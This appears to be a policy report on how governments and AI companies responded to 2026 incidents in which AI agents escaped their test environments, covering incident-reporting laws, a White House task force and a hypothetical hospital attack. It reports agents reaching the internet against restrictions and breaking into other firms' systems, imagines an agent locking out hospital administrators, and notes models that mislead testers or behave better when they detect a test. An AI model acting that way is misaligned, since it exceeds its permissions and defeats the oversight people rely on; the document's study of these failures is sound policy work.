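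OpenAI also invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to study the agents' behavior. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the three worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, took no payment, and received more than a thousand unredacted records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was graded, whereas many news reports had assumed that they were trying to steal the answers.

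This review dealt mostly with July 7 to 13. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's internal investigation and its plans to fix the problems. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information except a description of the review's scope and terms, but the reviewers say they lost nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

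The outside review therefore explains the agents' behavior fairly well, but not why people at OpenAI missed the warnings. For the period from late May to early July, the public has to rely almost entirely on the company's account of its own failure. The Columbia board also started on terms set by the organization it was investigating, but it was able to rewrite them. Wijk and his colleagues could not rewrite theirs, and they had six days for the review.

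Officials began asking questions on August 3. The leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company. A subpoena can obtain internal messages that the outside reviewers did not study. But an attorney general is looking for violations of the law, and much of the evidence may never become public.

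The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that had escaped their test environments. Congress has also taken testimony, including *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), which used recent cyber incidents to urge two House Oversight subcommittees to strengthen the institutions that deal with them. None of these inquiries resembles the commissions that followed the Challenger disaster or September 11, which had a public mandate to establish what went wrong across a whole system.

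### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models while it tightened security, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with tools. It also wrote clearer rules about who can stop a test and who must approve restarting it.

The most promising change is that OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity that triggers an alert of the most severe kind, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, the reverse of NASA's approach before Challenger. If staff had classed the June alert as severe, the rule would probably have changed the outcome. However, staff who see many false alarms may get used to clearing alerts quickly.

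Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it explained in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). This makes another visa application much less likely, but tests without the internet may reveal less about how a model will behave once customers use it.

These measures change how people work, which many government reorganizations after earlier disasters failed to do. But the measures are expensive, and OpenAI says they have significantly delayed its research. The companies can relax them at any time, and no regulator checks whether the companies still follow them.

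### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the six companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties or timetable, though Trump has called it "morally binding."

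On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The new name appears throughout the documents that followed, often as "SI," but it doesn't change what anyone has to do.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff. The body has no statutory authority and no budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

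The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Stan reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) that Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and other problems, while Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will lead work on the accord. The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability." According to a White House account of the meeting, nobody discussed new laws or rules.

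A small group with direct access to the president can move faster than a new department, and its members have real powers in their other jobs. But the same is true of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which, unlike this group, was created by law. All four leaders have another full-time job, and Clayton took over an office weakened by deep staff cuts.

The Force also combines conflicting roles. Ferguson is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic while helping to lead a body that seeks their cooperation. A company that reports a mistake to the Force may be informing the head of an agency that is deciding whether to take it to court. This conflict is easier to see than the one reformers blamed at the offshore drilling regulator.

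*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. INPO, the reactor owners' institute, is an encouraging precedent, but it had little influence at Peach Bottom until the regulator closed the plant, and the Super Intelligence Force has no legal power to order closures.

### Defining a control incident

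The most practical part of the response came on October 16, when three federal agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian computer networks. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where companies test models.

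The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An incident can qualify even if it affects no one outside the company. If a hacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not a control incident. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

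The most important early signal in the Hugging Face case came in May, when an agent reached the internet against its operator's restrictions. Under these definitions, that was arguably already a control incident, long before the agent harmed another company. If OpenAI had used these definitions at the time, the team that saw it would have had a reason to file a report that the security staff could find in July.

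The guidance covers all three steps of detection. It recommends that companies monitor agents for unexpected activity, check that the monitors work, agree in advance on criteria for recognizing an incident, and build ways to stop agents quickly. After an incident, it recommends that they keep the evidence, strengthen their controls before restarting an agent, and tell affected parties, the government and the public. It also recommends that companies give outsiders a way to report incidents to them, which might have helped the Philadelphia police if they had realized that the tip came from an AI model.

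The agencies have not settled how to rank incidents. They tell companies to create their own severity scores, and they list a common method as future work. Without one, two companies could score the same event very differently. Reports of dangerous incidents could also get lost among many reports of harmless ones, as happened with the FAA's data on close encounters near Washington. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can rank events because it has a model of each plant, but nobody has a comparable model of how an agent's small violation turns into a catastrophe.

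The agencies could publish within three months of the July incident because the work had begun before it. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on May 14, following a 2025 federal directive, and more than 400 people attended. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes the gaps participants identified, including monitoring, keeping evidence and sharing information. This is an example of Kingdon's policy stream, and in this case the proposal already being developed addressed the problem that the event exposed.

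Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves the organizations that agents attack dangerously exposed. The ten practices include coordinating with affected parties, but the practices are voluntary.

### From threats to leniency

In October the administration seemed to favor punishment. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes how the administration embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Force's leaders demanded that companies report incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

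A month later, at a closed meeting on November 12, the Force tried a different approach. It advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability, for at least the next 12 months, for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software company, attributes this account to an unnamed administration official. Officials at the meeting argued that existing standards for regulatory action might discourage companies from sharing information.

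The change makes sense because, as Hoefer points out, other developers can learn from a candid report what failed and when engineers knew about it, but a regulator, a prosecutor or somebody suing the company can use the same facts against it. The FAA offered pilots immunity to solve the same problem.

AI companies have much weaker protection than pilots. Federal rules give pilots immunity, whereas the Force has only given advice, which agencies may ignore and which lapses in a year unless they extend it. The advice doesn't bind state attorneys general, private plaintiffs or the European Union. Pilots report to NASA rather than the FAA, but Michael's reporting system will belong to the task force that includes the chairman of the FTC. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is still safer to say as little as possible.

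The advice might also be too lenient. Emergent's account of the November meeting mentions no exceptions like those in the FAA's immunity. If agencies excuse every company that reports an incident, a company that neglected basic precautions could escape the consequences by reporting the incident that resulted.

### What the existing laws required

No federal law clearly requires a US company to report that its agents have broken out of a test. Federal computer crime law is also a poor fit, because it applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to do that.

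California has a reporting law, SB 53, but state officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet its threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident," or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It limits the term to four situations:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and this leads to death or injury;
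- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was injured in July, so only the last situation could have applied, and it depends on a difficult judgment about whether the risk of a catastrophe had increased. A high threshold spares officials from reading thousands of trivial reports. But the state then learns of an incident only once it is a disaster or close to one, so the law does little to collect the reports of smaller failures that helped aviation. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, but Fischer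 and Presta note that both states use essentially the same definition.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the direct effects of the Medicare breach were minor but called it "completely unacceptable." In November, Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that his government was planning tougher measures on AI.

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the American laws. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face incident, but it is unclear whether it had to. The Next Web points out that the duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI says the main cause was a research model it never released. The act also defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disruption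 of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count too, but this guidance isn't binding.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. Fischer and Presta write that it then opened an investigation, but this was apparently not a formal one. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may have to show that the law covers a model OpenAI never put on the market before it can use those powers over the July incident.

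## What would follow a more serious AI incident?

By the end of November 2026, no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the definition that triggers mandatory reporting in California, New York or Illinois, according to Fischer and Presta. An incident that clearly met it would probably involve deaths. The record of earlier disasters supports six predictions about how the United States would respond if an agent, acting without instructions, killed people or shut down an essential service. The probabilities are rough judgments because the record consists of a few very different disasters. Each prediction's time period starts when the public learns that an AI agent was responsible.

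| Prediction | Probability | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Existing agencies get new duties before a new regulator opens | 85% | A new federal regulator of AI developers starts work first |
| Repairs target the last failure and leave competitive pressure alone | 85% | Within two years, binding limits slow training or releases at all the leading US developers |
| The main new body lacks authority or money | 75% | Within two years, it has its own secure budget and can demand records and halt a test |
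| Reports arrive faster than officials can act on them | 70% | After three years, an outside audit finds that companies report candidly and officials resolve most serious reports within 90 days |
| Detection improves most for small, frequent events | 70% | After three years, the time to find new kinds of failure has fallen as much as the time to find familiar ones |
| The effort shrinks within five years | 50% | After five years, the main body has kept its staff and no major rule is looser |

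### The basis for the predictions

Governments will probably turn to existing agencies first because these already have staff and legal powers. Chatham House, a London think tank, studied what past crises imply for AI and found that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. Dodd-Frank gave most of its new work to existing regulators. In 2026, President Trump chose four serving officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force, and three existing agencies wrote the guidance on control incidents.

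The best counterexample is the Transportation Security Administration, which Congress created ten weeks after September 11 to take over airport screening from private companies. But the government could hire and train screeners quickly, whereas a new AI regulator would need engineers, whom AI companies pay far more than the government does. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, had no visible part in the task force at its launch, although CISA helped write the guidance two weeks later.

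Governments and companies usually repair the part that failed, because they can do it soon and test the result. NASA redesigned the booster joint after Challenger, but pressure to fly on schedule returned before Columbia and again with Starliner. The AI companies' main changes in 2026, such as monitoring more tests and cutting off internet access, also targeted the way agents had just escaped. OpenAI did pause some training, but a company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors.

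A binding limit on everyone would solve that problem, but it would be hard to pass. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed on September 30 about whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

The prediction that a new body would be weak is based on NASA's safety office, the Director of National Intelligence and the Financial Stability Oversight Council. Agencies that stand to lose power can usually bargain for a weaker new body. The Super Intelligence Force already fits this pattern because it has no budget and, as Stan reported, no statutory authority. A strong new body is still possible. Dodd-Frank let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve so that Congress could not withhold it in the annual budget, but Congress nearly halved the cap on that money in 2025.

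Reports piled up at the FBI after 2001 and at the Federal Aviation Administration before the collision over the Potomac, but AI companies have only begun to produce reports. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes six more incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September along with its own reporting scheme. After a fatal incident, companies would have good reason to report anything that looked similar, and the government still has no common scale for ranking the reports. The predicted backlog could also fail to form because companies fear lawsuits enough to stay silent, which is why the test in the table includes candor.

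Detection is easiest to improve for small, frequent events because engineers can compare many examples and check whether a new monitor catches them. A rare event may be unlike anything they have seen, which is probably why Anthropic's first review missed the visa applications.

The last prediction is the least certain, because past reforms lasted for very different periods. Interior's Accident Investigation Board lasted a year or two. Congress loosened Dodd-Frank after eight years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept its data office for twenty. Newspapers lost interest in Deepwater Horizon within months, but repeated AI incidents might hold the public's attention for longer, or people might get used to them.

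### An AI agent disables a hospital network

Hospitals have already been through a similar incident, though it didn't involve an AI agent. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Chatham House reports that it hit more than a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and cost the health service £92 million. Some trusts switched off their systems because central advice came too late. On the evening of the attack, an independent researcher stopped the program from spreading by registering a web address.

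WannaCry exploited a known weakness for which Microsoft had already issued a patch. Britain's National Audit Office later reported that inspectors had checked the cybersecurity of 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack and that none had passed. The health service had received and understood the warning, but most trusts had not acted on it.

Suppose that in 2027 an American company is testing an AI agent by having it defend a simulated business against intruders. The agent finds a way onto the internet and gets into the systems of a real firm that runs the computers of 40 hospitals. It treats the firm's administrators as the intruders, changes their passwords and cuts the hospitals off from their patient records. The hospitals turn ambulances away for six days, and several patients die after delays in treatment.

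**The first week.** Hospital staff would notice the outage within minutes but would probably blame criminals, because ransomware attacks on hospitals are common. The AI company might not know at first that its agent was involved, as happened with OpenAI in July, in which case California's 24-hour deadline would not have started.

A wrong guess about who was responsible could be dangerous. If officials suspected a foreign government, they might threaten retaliation before anyone had examined the AI company's records. The firm that ran the hospitals' computers would hold much of the other evidence, and its lawyers might hesitate to share it. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, notes that the federal law that supports sharing cyber threat information was due to expire in December 2026.

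Three months after the incident, the company would probably have admitted responsibility, suspended similar tests and published a report. Other developers would have searched their records and found smaller cases of their own. Congressional committees would be holding hearings, while state attorneys general demanded documents and families sued.

The hospitals would blame the company that let the agent escape, and the AI industry would blame the poor security that let it in. Both would have a case, as both official inquiries into Challenger did. Which explanation prevailed would affect who paid. Eastland describes an unsettled dispute over who should bear the cost when a model goes wrong, and Senator Josh Hawley told the September hearing that the rule should be "if you break it, you pay for it."

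Congress would look for a bill it could pass quickly. Mandatory incident reporting is the most likely candidate, because several states already require it and specialists have argued over the details for years. Stricter security rules for hospital contractors are another possibility. Both would be useful, but neither would reduce the pressure on developers to test powerful agents quickly.

One year after the incident, an existing agency, perhaps CISA or NIST, would be collecting reports under a new law or as a condition of federal contracts. If Congress had also created a commission, it would probably still be at work, since the September 11 and financial crisis commissions each took 20 months.

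If the agency received 3,000 reports in its first year and had 15 analysts who could each investigate one a week, they would get through about 750. Much would depend on whether they could pick out the few hundred most serious reports.

Developers would by then be good at noticing when an agent leaves its test environment, perhaps within hours instead of weeks. That would be an improvement, but officials would probably also claim credit for a year without another hospital shutdown, even though that would prove very little.

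**After five years**, the agents in use would be very different from those the rules described. Many would work inside hospitals with permission to change records, and some would run on openly released models that no developer monitors. Suppose one of them, used to tidy up medication lists, slowly introduces errors over several months. It never leaves its assigned system, so monitors built to catch escapes raise no alarm. Nurses report odd entries to the software supplier, which treats each one as a typing mistake.

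The reports would exist, but somebody would have failed to recognize what they meant. This would repeat the earlier failure if the company had also seen and misread signs of trouble before the hospitals went down. The outcome would be better if the agency had kept a few analysts free to look for patterns that didn't fit the rules, but that kind of office is the easiest to cut after several quiet years.

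### Would a warning shot change much?

People who work on AI policy often call an incident a warning shot if it is serious enough to change minds but not so serious that it is too late to respond. Some expect a warning shot to bring about changes that they have not achieved through argument. Their favorite precedent is the explosion at the Soviet nuclear plant at Chernobyl in April 1986. Five months later, countries on both sides of the Cold War signed conventions that required them to notify one another of nuclear accidents and offer help.

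Chatham House thinks a crisis leads to international rules only if it harms all the major powers, so that none sees an advantage in it, and institutions capable of responding already exist. People must also be able to agree on what happened and why, and somebody must have enough recognized authority to act quickly. After Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency gave governments a place to negotiate. COVID-19 harmed every country, but governments disputed its origin, distrusted one another's experts and competed for vaccines.

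The hospital case would meet these conditions poorly internationally, because only one country would be harmed and no international body has the necessary powers. It would meet them better within the United States. Chatham House expects governments to coordinate more easily after a narrow technical crisis in a field such as health care, where people already accept experts' authority. Britain reorganized its response to cyberattacks after WannaCry, but the attack led to very little international regulation.

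The think tank's main example of success is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, though it says this success is still disputed. Its evidence is that central banks quickly acted together and governments adopted large reforms, including more data reporting and early-warning systems. It doesn't test whether warnings came earlier after the reforms. Regulators overlooked hedge funds' borrowing before March 2020, and they knew about Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses but didn't force the bank to fix them. So the four conditions may be a good guide to whether governments will adopt reforms, but they don't show that the reforms will improve detection.

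Some people who want an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence doubt that any warning shot would produce an adequate response. It would have to come early enough, happen suddenly and surprise people who had grown used to smaller incidents. The public would also have to believe that AI caused it. Even then, people might demand more AI instead of less. After a cyberattack, for example, companies can argue that hospitals need better AI systems to defend them.

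The hospital case would be sudden and frightening, and company records could establish the cause. The demand for AI defenses is the most serious obstacle to restraint, partly because it would be reasonable, since defensive systems might stop the next agent. A good reporting law would be major progress to someone worried mainly about accidents, but a failure to someone who thinks only a worldwide halt is adequate. The historical record makes a halt look very unlikely but gives much more hope for narrower reforms.

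### Sputnik

A shock can also speed up a technology. On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It hurt nobody, but it showed Americans that Soviet rockets might soon be able to carry nuclear weapons to their cities. Within a year the United States had set up NASA and a military research agency now called DARPA. Congress raised the budget of the National Science Foundation from about $40 million to $134 million in one year.

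The alarm was partly false, because the "missile gap" that politicians said favored the Soviet Union did not exist. The United States approved its first spy satellites in early 1958, and by 1961 their photographs had helped show that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. The burst of spending that accelerated the arms race therefore also improved detection. Restraint and better detection are separate goals, and a shock may bring one without the other.

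An AI shock would be most like Sputnik if a rival country caused it or if it revealed a useful military ability. If a Chinese agent disabled an American military network, Congress would probably pay for faster development. The hospital case is closer to Three Mile Island, where an American company endangered Americans and the public turned against the technology. Utilities canceled dozens of planned reactors in the following years, although orders had dried up before the accident. But if officials spent the first week blaming China for the hospital attack, people might accept the argument for faster development before the truth came out.

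### Does the history apply to AI?

AI changes much faster than the technologies in the earlier cases. The Interior Department took 17 months to separate offshore leasing from safety, and financial regulators took 14 years to start permanently collecting data on private repo loans. Both reforms were still relevant when they arrived because oil wells and repo loans had not changed much. AI developers release new models several times a year, so a rule that takes three years to write may describe agents that nobody uses anymore. General duties to investigate and repair failures will therefore probably last longer than detailed technical requirements.

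A few companies also hold most of the evidence. Investigators of the Potomac collision could use the government's own radar data, but the record of an AI agent's actions is usually stored on its developer's computers. Companies have commercial reasons to keep that record secret, and governments may classify anything that reveals a useful weapon. Rivalry with China gives both more reason for secrecy. The Army's pilots never learned how often their helicopters came close to airliners, because nobody gave them the data. Secrecy could likewise keep AI developers from learning about one another's close calls.

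Anyone can download an openly released model and run it privately, so its developer has no records to search after an incident and may not find out that there was one. Nuclear power and aviation had no close equivalent to this gap. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto experiment from June 2026 in which publicly available models powered a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to another. This worm could adapt its strategy as it spread.

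In other ways, AI incidents are much easier to investigate. An agent can leave a complete log of its commands and written reasoning, whereas NASA's investigators had to reconstruct Columbia's last minutes from debris and sensor data. The logs are useful only if the company keeps them and the agent can't alter them. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance of October 2026 recommends keeping tamper-resistant logs and reconstructing what the agents did.

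Engineers can also repeat an event cheaply. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test in 1 of every 200 runs. If engineers repeat the test 1,000 times, the chance that they will see at least one breakout is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 percent.

AI engineers can then change the agent's training and run the test again. About 600 runs without a breakout would rule out the old rate at the usual 5 percent threshold. The space shuttle never flew often enough for a test like this, but AI engineers could test a reform in days.

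Repetition is less useful for the rarest dangers. Ruling out a one-in-a-million risk would take about 3 million runs, and engineers can't repeat an attack on a working hospital. They would have to build an imitation, and a model that can tell the difference may behave better there than in the hospital. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, encourages models to mislead testers and investigators, and that nobody has a reliable way to minimize this.

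Aviation is also a better guide than September 11 because there are many small AI incidents, at least for ordinary failures by agents. The comparison with terrorists fits better when a capable agent hides its behavior.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, an AI governance think tank, published a brief by Zaheed Kara in September 2026 with seven proposals for incident reporting laws. Evidence from past reforms supports some of the proposals much more strongly than others.

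| Proposal | Evidence from earlier cases | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Strong: aviation and nuclear power learned a great deal from them | Too many reports, unless somebody ranks them |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Strong: the Hugging Face intrusion came from a test | This is the companies' most secret work |
| Require independent investigations of serious events | Good: the Columbia board looked well beyond the failed part | Investigators need a legal right to the evidence |
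| Make it easier to trace agents | Limited, but it might have helped the Philadelphia police | People running open models can remove any label |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Good: flight recorders made many accidents explicable | Storage costs and customers' privacy |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | Good: pilots kept reporting under partial immunity | It may excuse negligence |
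| Require repairs, check them and share the lessons | Strong: many earlier warnings led to no action | Officials must be able to judge a repair |

The seventh proposal addresses the most persistent weakness in the record, which is that warnings did not lead to enough action. Controllers near Washington repeatedly asked for changes to a dangerous helicopter route, and bank examiners issued 31 findings about Silicon Valley Bank, which still failed. More reports would not have helped in either case. GovAI notes that the European Union's rules, although stricter than American ones, don't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

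The order in which a government adopts these proposals also matters. If it required reports of near misses first and left repairs for a later law, that law might never pass, and the reports might go unanalyzed, like those at the Interior Department. A smaller scheme that covered only serious events but included all seven steps would probably do more for safety.

### A national security incident regime

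Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a more demanding system. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would have to write a "national security case," a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours. A government agency could then help contain the damage, examine the model and require all relevant developers to improve their security.

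Under this definition, a developer must report any event that contradicts one of its safety claims, even if no harm results. If it claims that its agent can't reach the internet without permission, for example, it must report the first time the agent does so. NASA's design rules barred the space shuttle's fuel tank from shedding dangerous debris, but engineers gradually came to accept the debris. Requiring developers to report every broken claim to an outside agency would make this kind of gradual acceptance easier to notice. Developers could still protect themselves by making vague claims, so someone independent would have to review the claims.

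The largest gap in Ortega's plan is that it covers only publicly released systems, which would leave out the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion. He says developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too, and the events of 2026 make that extension look essential. The plan would also give one agency a great deal of power, which it might still hesitate to use, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did at Davis-Besse.

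### A congressional inquiry

*How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), a brief for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, calls on the government to examine systemic failures with a view to meaningful regulation. Before the incidents, Lieu (2025), a Democratic congressman, had already called for a House select committee on AI with its own staff, public hearings and witnesses under oath. Ready-made proposals like this often succeed after a disaster, and this one would address a real gap.

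Voluntary requests have produced limited results. The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* describes two letters, with 51 signatures in total, asking how the companies' agents had escaped. The companies don't have to answer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to the September hearing, according to Hawley. A committee with subpoena power could demand his testimony and OpenAI's internal messages about the missed warnings of May and June.

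Congress can investigate technical matters well, as a House committee did after Challenger, but its inquiry could split along party lines, as the financial crisis commission did. A disagreement about the causes would do less harm if the committee published the evidence for engineers and other governments to use. The inquiry should also start soon after the incident, because companies may not keep logs for years unless required to.

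### Reporting beyond the leading companies

New York's law covers models that take a lot of money and computing power to train. Matias and Zhang argue that these criteria are a poor way to identify dangerous agents, because a cheaper model can do serious harm if it has enough freedom and access to powerful tools. They would judge risk by how independently an agent works and where people use it, and collect reports from everyone involved in deploying it. In the hospital case, the contractor and the hospitals could have to report as well as the developer.

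The developer often can't see what happens after release, and even in July's test the victim noticed the intrusion first. But requiring every business that uses an agent to report incidents would cover an enormous number of organizations, many of which could not tell a dangerous malfunction from an ordinary software fault. A voluntary channel would suit most of them better, with mandatory reporting for hospitals, banks and other essential services.

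Aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. US airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, while pilots can voluntarily report their own mistakes to NASA. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and discusses how to combine mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels. It also considers whether reports should go to a regulator or to an agency that can't punish anyone. The experience of pilots favors sending reports of near misses to an agency without the power to punish, but reports of deaths and major damage should go to an authority that can intervene.

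### Liability, secrecy and burden

The administration has begun to address companies' fear that candid reports will be used against them in court, but accounts of its AI task force's November discussions differ on whom the task force wants to protect. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, says officials discussed letting critical infrastructure providers describe attacks without fear of legal consequences. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) says the task force urged regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out attacks.

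In the hospital case, protecting the hospitals would encourage them to call for help early. Protecting the AI company might persuade it to come forward, but could also reduce the penalty for careless testing. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS, would protect companies from liability for taking part in the reporting system but allow penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. That seems a better balance, provided the protection covers only the act of reporting and injured patients can still sue over the harm itself.

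The need for secrecy is a stronger argument against publishing incident reports than against writing them. A full account of how an agent broke into a hospital contractor could help someone repeat the attack and might reveal a developer's trade secrets. The government could receive the full account, warn other developers confidentially and publish a shorter version once the weakness was fixed. But secrecy also protects officials and companies from criticism, and the nuclear industry's confidential warnings to Peach Bottom had little effect for years. Setting a publication date for each report that only an outside body could postpone would limit the abuse of secrecy.

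Reporting would burden small companies more than large ones. A large developer already keeps logs and employs people to read them, so another report would cost it little, while a small company might have to hire someone. A short standard form would help with less serious events. The government would bear a larger burden, which is easier to overlook. IAPS points out that agencies need money and technical skill to analyze the reports they receive. In *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the former NSA official Vinh Nguyen argues that the industry can regulate itself effectively if it works with the government and others. That would spare the government some work, but it would still need enough engineers of its own to know when the industry had missed something.
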